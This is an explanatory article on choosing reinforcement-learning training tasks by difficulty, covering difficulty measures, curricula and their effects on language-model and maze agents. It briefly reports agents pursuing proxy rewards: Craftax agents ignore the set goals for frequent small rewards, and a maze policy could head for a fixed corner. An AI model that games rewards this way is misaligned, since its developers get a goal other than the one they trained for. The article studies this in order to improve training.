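# Choosing training tasks by difficulty in reinforcement learning: methods, measures and effects on generalisation

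## Training on many tasks, and why the choice of tasks matters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent or learner, by trial and error. The program takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the program so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely. A single situation is seldom enough to train on. A program that should find its way through any maze needs to train on many mazes, and a language model (a program that writes text one fragment at a time) needs many maths problems to get good at maths. A person or another program therefore has to decide which tasks the learner trains on, in what order and how often. This choice affects how quickly the learner improves and what it can do afterwards, and it can also affect which goal the learner ends up pursuing.

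### A maze agent and a language model

At each step in a maze, the agent sees the few squares around it and either turns or moves forward. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing before that. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it sees into a probability for each possible action. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's numerical settings, called weights. One run through the maze, up to the exit or a time limit, is an *episode*, and the total reward over the episode is the *return*. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step. With γ = 0.99, the reward for exiting shrinks to about 0.82 after 20 steps and about 0.37 after 100, so shorter routes give a higher discounted return.

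*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), applies the same vocabulary to language models. The model is the policy. An action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), which the model chooses based on the problem and everything it has written so far. The reward comes only at the end, when a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They usually apply no discount, so the return equals this final reward.

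One particular maze, or one particular maths problem, is a *task*. Researchers who work with simulated environments often call this a *level*. Jiang (2023) uses the two words as synonyms in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, where a level is one setting of whatever can vary in the environment, such as the positions of the walls.

The *success rate* p of a task is the share of attempts at it that the current policy gets right. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, define it for maths problems as the probability that an answer drawn from the current model passes the check. Because this probability can't be computed exactly, they estimate it from repeated attempts, using 32 per problem when they tracked a fixed set of 1,495 school-level problems through a training run. The success rate changes as the model trains. A problem with p = 0.1 today may have p = 0.6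 after more training, and Li and colleagues found that p can also fall.

### What an update does

Training alternates between attempts and updates. The current policy makes a batch of attempts. The algorithm works out, for each action, whether the return that followed was better or worse than usual, and then shifts the weights so that better-than-usual actions become more probable. Jiang gives the standard formula for the direction of the shift:

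∇J(θ) ∝ E[ Σₜ (Rₜ − bₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return of a policy with weights θ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the policy choosing action aₜ in situation sₜ. Rₜ is the return from step t onwards, and the baseline bₜ is an estimate of the return the policy normally gets from that point. The update makes the action more likely when Rₜ is above bₜ and less likely when it is below. In maze work, a second network that learns to predict returns usually supplies the baseline.

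Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for language models, does not use the second network. Instead, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the baseline is the average score of those attempts. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (GRPO then rescales these numbers, which does not affect the point here.) If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every attempt counts 0 and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

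Attempts at a hopeless problem use up computing time without changing the model, which is the plainest reason why the choice of tasks matters. Problems quickly become hopeless as they get longer. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of finding a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps in it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a ten-step solution about 35 per cent of the time and a forty-step solution about 1.5 per cent of the time. The maze agent has the same problem, since a policy that starts by moving at random may never reach the exit of a large maze and so never receive a reward. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) gives sparse and delayed rewards as the main reason for shaping the sequence of training situations.

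### Uniform sampling, and three ways to depart from it

The simplest procedure, *uniform sampling*, draws every training task at random from a fixed distribution. It is the baseline for the other methods. People who work with simulated environments call it domain randomisation.

Jiang considers uniform sampling of tasks a strong baseline in many cases, though its weakness is that the task-generating program determines the distribution of tasks, so sampling uniformly does not guarantee an even spread of easy and hard ones. In a car-racing simulator, for instance, random generation produced tracks of average complexity with few sharp turns, so an agent trained on them got little practice at sharp turns.

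A *curriculum*, in the broad sense, is any rule that changes which tasks the learner trains on, or how often, in the course of training. It can order the tasks, filter them, or change how often each one comes up. Imagine a pool of 100 maths problems, 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard, and a budget of 1,000 draws:

| Rule | Easy draws | Medium draws | Hard draws | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
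| Uniform sampling | 500 | 300 | 200 | mixed throughout |
| Order from easy to hard | 500 | 300 | 200 | easy, then medium, then hard |
| Filter to medium only | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | the same throughout |
| Make hard problems three times as likely | 357 | 214 | 429 | mixed throughout |

Filtering and reweighting change how much the learner trains on each task, whereas ordering alone does not. An experiment that finds no benefit from ordering is therefore weak evidence about whether filtering or reweighting helps.

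Methods often combine these operations. Li and colleagues tested a rule that both filters and orders problems. It trains only on problems within one band of success rates and moves the band towards harder problems in stages. Jiang's Prioritized Level Replay reweights mazes by scoring how much the agent can still learn from each one and replaying high-scoring mazes more often. By default, the method in *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) fills half of each training batch with high-scoring levels and the other half with random ones, so every level keeps some chance of appearing.

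One formula covers all of this. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, write P(z) for the distribution of examples that the learner should ultimately master and W_λ(z) for a weight between 0 and 1 on each example z, where λ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The learner then trains on

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z)

Weights of 0 or 1 filter the tasks, weights in between change how often each task appears, and weights that vary with λ put the tasks in order. Their own definition of a curriculum is narrower. The weights may only rise, the training mix must become steadily more diverse, and every weight must equal 1 at λ = 1, so that training ends on the full target distribution. A rule that keeps to medium problems until the last step does not meet this definition, although recent papers call it a curriculum too. The end condition is useful in practice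 because a learner that finishes on the full mix has at least trained on the tasks it will meet, in the right proportions.

### Speed, average and robustness

People who recommend a curriculum may want any of three different things from it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Researchers choosing training tasks may want the learner to improve faster. In *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) distinguish time to threshold, which is how long the learner takes to reach a chosen level of performance, from asymptotic performance, which is its level once learning has levelled off. The method that is ahead early in training may not finish ahead. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, starting with the 5,000 most common words and adding 5,000 more on each pass until it reached 20,000.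 For roughly the first billion updates, this network was behind one that had used the full vocabulary from the start. It then overtook and finished slightly ahead, with an average log-rank for the correct word of 2.78 against 2.83, where lower is better. The language-model experiments in *Ladders of Thought* (2026) show a similar pattern, in which random order made reasonable progress early on but levelled off at a lower accuracy than easy-to-hard order.

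Narvekar and colleagues distinguish comparisons that count the time spent on preparatory tasks from those that leave it out, and a curriculum can look much better when that time is left out. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, avoid the problem by giving every schedule the same number of updates. They add that a curriculum may affect the speed of learning more than the final result.

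A different aim is a better *average on new tasks*, meaning tasks that were not in training, which may be as hard as the training tasks or harder. Mordig and colleagues trained models on arithmetic word problems that take one to five steps of inference, then tested them on unseen problems of that length and on problems with six to eighteen steps. An average can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), each order favoured the kind of task that came last in training, so easy-to-hard order favoured the hard regions of the test and hard-to-easy order favoured the easy ones. Neither order did as well overall as mixing tasks uniformly.

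The remaining aim is *robustness*, meaning good performance on the hardest solvable tasks and performance that holds up when the mix of tasks changes. The average success rate over all tasks is the wrong measure of this. Rutherford and colleagues instead use a *worst-case score*, based on a risk measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the policy's average success rate on the α per cent of tasks where it does worst, for a chosen α.

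Suppose there are ten mazes, all solvable. Policy A solves each of them 80 per cent of the time. Policy B always solves eight of them, but solves the other two only 10 and 30 per cent of the time. B has the higher average, 84 per cent against 80. With α = 20, the worst-case score is the average over each policy's two worst mazes, which is 20 per cent for B and 80 for A. If the *deployment distribution* (the mix of tasks the learner meets in use) had eight mazes of the kind that B mostly fails and two of the kind it always solves, B's average would fall to 36 per cent and A's would still be 80.

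Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 random solvable levels, run the policy for ten episodes on each, and pick out the worst α per cent. They then run the policy on those levels again and report only the second set of results. This removes the bias that comes from choosing levels on the basis of poor results. If a policy's true success rate is 50 per cent on every level, a few hundred of the 10,000 levels will still show two successes or fewer in ten episodes by bad luck, and the worst 5 per cent will average about 18 per cent. Fresh episodes on the same levels bring the figure back to about 50 per cent. Restricting the sample to solvable levels also matters, because otherwise the score would mostly count mazes that have no route to the exit.

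### Early history

The idea that a network should begin with easy material goes back at least to Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*. Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with relative clauses ("boys who chase dogs see girls"). The network failed when trained on the whole language at once, even with other starting weights and architectures. He then split training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, the second 7,500 simple and 2,500 complex ones, and so on up to 10,000 complex sentences in the fifth. The network then learned the language and could handle new sentences. It also succeeded when trained on the full language from the outset if its memory was limited to three or four words at first and extended in stages. Elman noted that other researchers had found the opposite on some problems,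 where a network had to see the whole data set from the beginning.

Rohde and Plaut (1999) challenged this result in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*. They ran similar simulations and found no need to start small. Simplified input hindered learning as they made the artificial language more like English by adding constraints on meaning as well as grammar.

Bengio and colleagues brought the question to machine learning more broadly and formally defined curriculum learning. In one experiment, a network had to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of its training on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Because this network saw more examples in total than one trained only on the general shapes, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together. It still did worse than the network with the curriculum.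 Random order nevertheless remained the norm, and Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021) wrote their survey, *Curriculum Learning*, partly because mainstream work had not adopted the method.

In all of these experiments the training data contained the right answer, so the model was corrected even on hard examples. A reinforcement learner may get no such correction from a hard task, as the eight failed attempts showed, so easy tasks also serve to provide its first rewards. Narvekar and colleagues reviewed the reinforcement-learning work in 2020. Their running example is Quick Chess, which teaches children chess through a series of smaller games, starting with only pawns on a five-by-five board. They also argued that systems such as the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo had used curricula implicitly, in part by playing against themselves.

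### Four views, and what divides them

There are now four main views on which tasks to favour.

- Easy tasks should come first, because the learner needs the skills they teach before hard tasks yield any reward.
- Training should concentrate on the hardest tasks, usually meaning those where the policy falls furthest short of what is achievable, because that is where a robust learner has to improve.
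- Tasks of intermediate difficulty deserve the most weight, because only a task that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails offers successes and failures to compare.
- Random sampling does about as well as any of these for the same budget, so the extra machinery is not worth having.

The experimental results appear to conflict. Easy-to-hard order beat random order in *Ladders of Thought* but lost to uniform mixing in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, and Mordig and colleagues found no consistent difference. Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of "hard". Mordig and colleagues call an arithmetic problem hard if its solution has many steps, while Li and colleagues call a problem hard if the current model usually gets it wrong. A long problem can therefore be hard by the first definition but easy by the second if the model is strong.

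Other disagreements are about how learning works. Starting with easy tasks assumes that skills learned on them carry over to hard ones, while favouring hard tasks assumes that skills carry over to easy ones, or at least that the learner keeps the skills it already has. Training heavily on hard tasks also leads the learner to overestimate how common they are, which may or may not harm its behaviour on ordinary tasks.

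The choice of tasks also affects what the reward reinforces. If the exit is in the top right-hand corner of every training maze, a policy that heads for that corner earns the same reward as one that looks for the exit. Training can distinguish the two only if some mazes have the exit elsewhere. When a model gets a maths problem right once in a hundred attempts, the update strengthens whatever the model did on that attempt, which may have been sound reasoning or a lucky guess.

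## How the difficulty of a task is measured

Every rule that favours easy, medium or hard tasks needs a number for how hard each task is. Some measures depend only on the task, so they can be calculated once, before training. Others also depend on the learner and change as it improves. Different measures can rank the same tasks in opposite orders.

### Scores fixed before training

*Structural labels* count features of a task, such as the number of inference steps in an arithmetic problem or the number of squares in a maze. A program that generates tasks usually produces these labels too, so they take little extra work to obtain. They don't always match actual difficulty, since a small maze with a deceptive corridor can be harder than a large open one. *LLM Complexity* (2026) compares length, running time and a computing budget as difficulty scores in supervised fine-tuning, where a model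 trains on worked answers rather than by trial and error. A score derived from language-model inference gave higher average accuracy than any of these.

People can grade difficulty by judgement, as in MATH, a widely used set of competition problems with levels from 1 to 5. In *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a small maths model trained on randomly chosen problems scored 88, 80, 77, 66 and 46 per cent on test problems from levels 1 to 5 respectively. Average accuracy fell with each level, but the grades are a poor guide to a single problem, since the model got nearly half of the level 5 problems right and 12 per cent of the level 1 problems wrong.

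Most problem sets have no human difficulty ratings, but a language model can rate the problems instead. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), which introduces the AdaRFT method, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate maths problems from 1 to 10 on a scale that competition enthusiasts use. More than 95 per cent of the ratings fell between 1 and 5, so the researchers limited the scale to that range and allowed half points.

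AdaRFT can also use the *success rate of a reference model*. A separate model attempts each problem several times, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the resulting score as

d = 100 × (1 − average reward of the reference model)

Measuring difficulty by a reference model's success rate requires one round of attempts before training. The measure is inaccurate where the reference model and the learner have different strengths. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, fits difficulty scores to the results of many models, which reduces the dependence on any one of them.

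None of these scores changes as the learner improves. AdaRFT compensates by choosing problems with higher scores when the learner succeeds more often than intended. That helps if the order of the problems stays right, but *Learning Like Humans* (2025) reports that a fixed ranking becomes less accurate as the learner changes. The paper's method re-estimates the difficulty of only the next batch, which takes much less computation than scoring the whole set again.

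### Success rate of the current policy

The direct measure of a task's difficulty is p, the current policy's success rate on it. Li and colleagues define difficulty as 1 − p. Estimating p takes repeated attempts at every task, and the estimate goes out of date with each policy update.

A learner can also have a low success rate on a task it is able to do, if it is pursuing other rewards. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write new training levels for the survival game Craftax, each with its own goal. The agents ignored these goals and pursued the small, frequent rewards that the game gives for things like eating and collecting resources. The success rate was therefore low both on levels that were too hard and on levels whose goals the agents ignored. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal,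 worth at least twice the agent's recent return on the normal game, so that a low success rate would again indicate a hard level.

For language models, researchers often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The probability of solving a task at least once in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, rises with the success rate p, so for any fixed k it ranks tasks in the same order as p. It also indicates which tasks are within reach of more attempts. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the gain from one further attempt, (1 − p)ᵏ p, to allocate a trained model's extra computing time. After eight attempts, a ninth adds about 0.2 percentage points on a problem with p = 0.5 and about 3.3 points on one with p = 0.05.

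### Regret and its two usual stand-ins

*Regret* compares the policy with the best that any policy could do on the same task:

Regret(π, x) = max over π′ of J(π′, x) − J(π, x)

J(π, x) is the expected return of policy π on task x. Suppose the shortest route through a maze takes 20 steps and the agent always takes 100. Its success rate is 1, so the maze looks mastered. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best return is 0.82 and the agent's is 0.37, so its regret is the difference, 0.45.

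Regret is also zero on impossible tasks, since no policy does better there. But calculating regret requires knowing the best return on the task, and finding that usually means solving the task, which is the goal of training. Mitsides and colleagues call exact regret intractable in complex environments for this reason. In a simple maze, though, a shortest-path program can find the best return, and a maths problem with a correct answer key has a best return of 1, so its regret is 1 − p. Using 1 − p still requires knowing that the problem is solvable. If the answer key is wrong, the formula gives the problem the highest regret, although there is nothing useful to learn from it.

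Work on simulated environments therefore uses estimates. Both of the usual ones rely on the *critic*, which is the second network that learns to predict returns. Write V(sₜ) for its prediction at step t. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which an episode went better than the critic predicted:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜᵀ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ),  with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

T is the length of the episode and rₖ the reward at step k. The surprise at step k, δₖ, is the reward plus the new prediction minus the old one. The inner sum adds up the surprises from step t onwards, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. Taking the maximum with 0 discards the steps where things went worse than predicted.

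*Maximum Monte Carlo* replaces the unknown best return with the highest return the learner has ever had on the task, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

Maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, two stand-ins for regret, are both inaccurate when the critic is. Maximum Monte Carlo also depends on R_max, the highest return the learner has achieved on the task. R_max is 0 until the learner first solves the task, so until then the measure scores a solvable task as if it were impossible. Positive value loss can differ from regret even with a perfect critic. Suppose rewards are 0 and 1, there is no discount, λ = 1, and the critic predicts the policy's success probability p throughout the episode. A success then scores 1 − p and a failure scores 0, so the average score is p(1 − p). This is highest for tasks the policy solves half the time, whereas regret is highest for solvable tasks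 it nearly always fails. With learned critics, Rutherford and colleagues found that both measures follow the success rate rather than regret.

### Learnability and learning progress

A popular measure is *learnability*, p(1 − p), which is the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives a related formula for GRPO, where a group of G attempts contributes nothing if all of them get the same score. The probability of that is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, which is lowest at p = 0.5.

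Learnability requires an estimate of the success rate p, but not of the best return. However, a success rate of one half does not prove that there is something to learn. For example, a model that guesses the answers to yes/no questions about coin tosses will stay at p = 0.5, so these questions will always have the maximum score.

*Learning progress* addresses this by measuring whether results are improving. *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fits a straight line to the average reward over a recent window of training steps and uses its slope. It does this for whole groups of problems, such as one subject area, because a single problem comes up too rarely to show a trend. *PAC* approximates the expected gain in reward from a small update as the size of the update multiplied by the reward gained per unit of change in that direction. Learnability reflects only the size, and a group of problems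 can cause large updates that don't raise reward, as the coin tosses would. *PAC* therefore divides each group's slope by the sum of the absolute slopes of all groups, adds one, and multiplies the result by a measure of update size.

A slope lags behind the learner because it needs data from several steps, and it is noisy because each average covers only a handful of attempts. A rising slope may also be due to training on other problems.

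### Four tasks, three rankings

In this example, four tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount. The policy solves task A nearly always, task B half the time and task C once in twenty attempts. Task D is impossible.

| Task | Success rate p | Best possible return | Regret | Learnability p(1 − p) | pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 1.00 |
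| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.996 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.34 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that trains on the tasks with the lowest success rate picks D first and wastes training time on it. Regret ranks C first and D last. Learnability ranks B first and gives the same score to A, which the policy has almost mastered, and C, which it has barely begun to solve. Learning progress is not in the table because it depends on how p has been changing, and the table shows p at only one moment.

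A method that uses only successes and failures can't compute the regret column without knowing that C is solvable. In those results, C and D differ by one success in twenty attempts.

### How noisy a few attempts are

Suppose the learner makes eight attempts at each task, a common number in GRPO. It fails all eight attempts at C with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, and C then looks the same as D. With 32 attempts the chance of confusing them is still 19 per cent, and it takes 90 attempts to bring it below 1 per cent.

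The estimates for C are also wrong when an attempt succeeds. With probability 0.28, C is solved exactly once in eight attempts, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.125 and an estimated learnability of 0.11, more than twice the true figure. C's measured learnability is therefore usually either zero or much too high. B's eight attempts all succeed or all fail less than 1 per cent of the time, so B almost never looks mastered or impossible, but its estimated success rate still has a standard error of 0.18.

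### Estimating difficulty without extra attempts

More attempts would reduce the noise, but generating them takes more compute than any other part of training a language model this way. A method called dynamic sampling generates extra attempts anyway. It draws more problems than it needs, has the model attempt each one several times, and discards those where every attempt got the same score. On MATH, dynamic sampling took 2.9 million attempts, compared with 737,000 for uniform sampling (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*).

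*SPEED-RL* (2025) saves some of this by screening each problem with a few attempts and making the rest only if the problem looks promising. But small screens are more likely to confuse C and D. Four attempts would miss C 81 per cent of the time.

**Tracking past outcomes.** The 2025 paper by Qu, Wang and colleagues proposes a method named MoPPS, which needs no additional attempts because it reuses the ones made for training. For every problem it keeps two running counts, α for successes and β for failures, both starting at 1. These define a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability, whose mean is α/(α + β). After k new attempts with s successes, the counts become

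α ← cα + (1 − c)α₀ + s,  β ← cβ + (1 − c)β₀ + (k − s)

where α₀ and β₀ are the starting counts and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much old evidence to keep. If C fails all eight attempts, its counts become 1 and 9 and its estimated success rate is 0.1 rather than 0. Suppose that the model has improved by the next visit and gets three out of eight. With c = 0.5, the counts become 4 and 10, and the estimate rises to 0.29. Old failures still count, but for less.

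MoPPS draws a random value from each problem's distribution and selects the problems whose values are closest to 0.5. Problems with little data have wide distributions, so MoPPS sometimes selects them even when their average is low. *CurES* (2025) also uses the mean of a Beta distribution to reduce the noise in success counts, but it resets its estimates at the start of each round of training instead of fading them gradually.

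MoPPS's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the measured success rates. (Rank correlation compares the order of two lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.) MoPPS matched the final accuracy of dynamic sampling fairly closely, using 25 per cent as many attempts on MATH and 21 per cent as many on a number puzzle. When the researchers instead scored every problem only once, with the starting model, training went well early on and then deteriorated. The paper also proves a bound on the error of the estimates, but the bound is very loose with eight attempts. Its allowance for sampling noise alone has to be about 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the bound to hold with 95 per cent probability.

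**Borrowing from reference models.** A tracker has no data on problems the model hasn't tried. *BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the model's success on them from the known success rates of a weak and a strong reference model. Suppose the current model solves 50 per cent of the latest batch, where the weak model solves 30 per cent and the strong one 70. The current model is halfway between them, so on an untried problem where the weak model scores 10 per cent and the strong one 60, the method predicts 35 per cent. It adds this prediction to the problem's counts as if it came from real attempts, with a weight that the researchers set. In their experiments, direct counts were accurate but slow to build up, while inferred counts helped early in training but became less reliable later. This is presumably because the model's success rates don't stay on a straight line between those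 of the two reference models.

**Predicting from the text.** Another approach is to train a small network to predict from a problem's text how well the current model will do, even on problems it has never seen. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) train one alongside the policy in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*. On MATH, their method, PCL, found problems of intermediate difficulty 12.1 times faster than filtering by attempts did. On DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition-level problems, it was 16.9 times faster.

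The network of Mahrooghi and colleagues predicts the standard deviation of the scores, √(p(1 − p)), instead of the success rate p. They designed it for very large collections, where a model rarely meets the same question twice and a tracker like MoPPS has almost no past results to use. On a set of more than three million questions, they trained five models with their method, with PCL and with ordinary GRPO, giving each the same eight processors. Their method ended ahead of ordinary GRPO on all five models, while PCL ended behind ordinary GRPO on four. This is only indirect evidence about how well PCL predicts, since the methods also differ in how they select questions.

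GPS (Qu et al., 2026) shares information between problems by training a single predictor on the whole history of outcomes. The paper proves that the best possible predictor using all problems' histories is at least as accurate as the best one using only each problem's own. The proof covers only ideal predictors, but the trained predictor was also more accurate than MoPPS in practice. Its predictions correlated with success on most test sets it had not trained on, though less so when the subject was far from the training problems.

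**Reading the critic.** Some language-model training does use a critic, and the critic's prediction before the model writes anything is already an estimate of difficulty. In the system of Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so an initial value V(s₀) translates into a success rate of (V(s₀) + 1)/2. They combine this with S recorded successes in N attempts:

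p̂ = (S + n p_c) / (N + n)

where p_c is the critic's estimate and n is the number of attempts it counts for. If the critic predicts 0.2 with n = 8 and the model gets four of its first eight attempts right, the combined estimate is 0.35. A new problem gets the critic's estimate alone, and no separate network is necessary. For a model with 35 billion parameters, Shen, Cheng and colleagues plotted the initial values against average returns from fresh attempts and found that the two moved together. The critic also told hard problems from easy ones among long failed answers. Failures on hard problems came out close to what it had expected, while failures on easy ones fell far below.

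Zhou and colleagues estimate a problem's failure rate from old attempts, weighting each by how likely the current model is to produce it compared with the model that wrote it. Suppose one stored answer is right and one is wrong, so the plain failure rate is 0.5. If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to write the right answer, and a third as likely to write the wrong one, the weights are 3 and ⅓ and the estimated failure rate falls to 0.1. An answer can be thousands of tokens long, and small changes in each token's probability multiply into extreme weights, so the method caps them. For problems with no stored attempts, it averages the failure rates of a small reference set, giving more weight to problems with similar text.

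### How accurate the estimates are

Zhou and colleagues also compared several kinds of estimator by training a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters separately with each one choosing the problems. They checked each estimate against the current model's failure rate over eight fresh attempts. This check is noisy, since two independent sets of attempts by the same model differed by about 0.17. The five existing estimators, which included a Bayesian tracker, a predictor based on similar problems and the model's own judgement of difficulty, all did considerably worse, with average errors above 0.25. Errors started to grow after about 40 training steps, as the model became less like the one that had produced the data. Many of the problems that an estimator rated at exactly 0.5 were actually very easy or very hard.

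An error of 0.25 is large, since answering 0.5 for every problem would do as well if true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. It is still compatible with the rank correlations reported for MoPPS, because an estimator can put problems in roughly the right order and be far off on each one. Such errors will do less harm to a method that only needs the order than to one that trains on problems within a narrow band of success rates.

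The reweighting method estimated difficulty almost as accurately as fresh attempts did, but more accurate estimates mostly made training faster. On a 500-problem test, the models trained with the reweighted estimates and the Bayesian tracker finished at 69.8 and 69.7 per cent respectively. Training with the model's own judgement of difficulty, which was less accurate than the tracker, also gave 69.8 per cent, and random selection gave 67.4.

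## The case for going from easy to hard

The argument for starting with easy tasks is that they give the learner its first rewards and teach it some of the skills it needs for longer tasks.

### Ten steps

Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row, the learner gets each step right with probability ½, and it receives a reward only if all ten are right. It then succeeds once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. With GRPO and eight attempts per problem, about 127 out of 128 groups contain no success and contribute nothing to the update.

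If the learner first trains on nine shorter tasks, which ask for only the first step, the first two steps, and so on, it finds the first step after about two tries. The two-step task then contains only one unknown step, so it also takes about two tries, as does every later stage. The ten stages take about 20 tries in total. With twenty steps, the learner would need about 40 tries with the shorter tasks and about a million without them.

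The example assumes that someone can build the shorter tasks and check the answers to them. It assumes that the steps are shared, so that the step learned on the shortest task is the same one that the ten-step task needs. It also assumes that steps stay learned. If the learner still got each earlier step right only 90 per cent of the time, the total would rise from 20 tries to about 34. If it forgot every step as soon as it moved on, the ten stages would take 2,046 tries, twice as many as attempting the full task from the outset. Real learners do forget, and training on easy and hard problems can interfere with each other. (The example also lets the learner master a step after a single success, which is unrealistic but helps both methods equally.)

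The figure of 1,024 is for a learner that trains only on the ten-step task. A learner that draws from all ten lengths at random needs about 70 tries, if a success on any task teaches every step in it. So most of the reduction in tries comes from including easy tasks, and a smaller part comes from putting them first.

### A theorem for language models

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose a curriculum has L stages, and getting from one stage to the next takes about C samples, where C is the L-th root of the number needed to learn the final task directly. Then

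direct training needs Cᴸ samples, and the curriculum needs L × C

With C = 2 and L = 10, these are the 1,024 and 20 in the example. The stages don't have to be exactly equal, because the saving remains exponential if the work in each is a small power of C.

The main requirement is that neighbouring stages are close in difficulty. Bu and colleagues compare a policy that has mastered the current stage with one that has mastered the next, and measure closeness by the largest factor by which any solution is more probable under the second. In the example, this factor is 2 between neighbouring stages and 1,024 between the untrained learner and the full task.

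They then prove that a simplified language model can meet this condition. The model receives d items, and a hidden rule uses k of them in a fixed order, combining each with the result so far. One such task is parity, where the input is a string of bits and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in k secret positions is odd. Before training, the model picks about equally among roughly d options at each step, so each extra step makes it about d times less likely to find the right path. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training needs at least on the order of d²ᵏ⁺² samples, compared with at most on the order of (k + 1)d² with a curriculum.

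The squared terms appear because a wrong choice of positions still gives the right parity half the time. A right choice at any one step therefore raises the success rate only slightly, and detecting a difference of about 1/d takes about d² samples.

Two kinds of curriculum reduce the number of samples needed for training. One stops the model after one step, then two, and so on, checking the intermediate result each time. The other gives the model most of a correct solution as a hint and shortens the hint in stages. In a simulation with eight bits and three secret positions, the model learned the task from 76 samples with either curriculum and from 1,600,076 with direct training.

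The theorem has demanding conditions, though:

- The model must already be able to do the individual operations, such as combining two bits, and must not lose this ability during training. It only has to learn which item to use next.
- Before training, it must give comparable probabilities to all the legal options, so that the right one is never extremely rare.
- A checker must be able to mark the intermediate results. This gives the curriculum learner information that the direct learner never gets, and in practice someone has to write the easier problems or the partial solutions.
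- The comparison is with plain gradient descent on the target task alone. Bu and colleagues note that methods that exploit the structure of a problem can do better than this. For parity, Gaussian elimination is one.

The benefit was much smaller with a real model. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on three sets of problems: MATH, Countdown (reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic) and Blocksworld (find the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks). Averaged over values of k from 1 to 256, pass@k was 13.4 per cent before training, 26.9 after ordinary GRPO, 29.0 with increasing depth and 28.5 with shrinking hints. On MATH, shrinking hints did worse than ordinary GRPO. The starting model could already solve about half of the MATH and Countdown problems at least once in 256 attempts, so rewards were rare but far from exponentially rare,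 which left less for the curriculum to improve.

Not every proof of this kind favours easy tasks. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that concentrating a teacher's worked solutions on problems where the current model struggles can exponentially reduce the number of solutions needed. Their proof makes no assumption about how hard the problems are.

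### When a random mix is enough

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied training on problems of mixed difficulty in no set order. In their theoretical model, a problem gives a starting state and L operations, and the learner must work out the final state. The learner already knows how to do each operation, as in the work of Bu and colleagues. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that it can learn short problems from final rewards alone. Beyond a critical length, an untrained learner's updates are exponentially small.

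If the lengths are mixed, an easy-to-hard order appears by itself. At first, only short problems produce useful updates. Learning from them raises the success rate on slightly longer problems, which then start to produce useful updates too. This works smoothly if each length is only a modest multiple of the previous one. If the jumps are large, progress stops for a long time at each one and then resumes abruptly.

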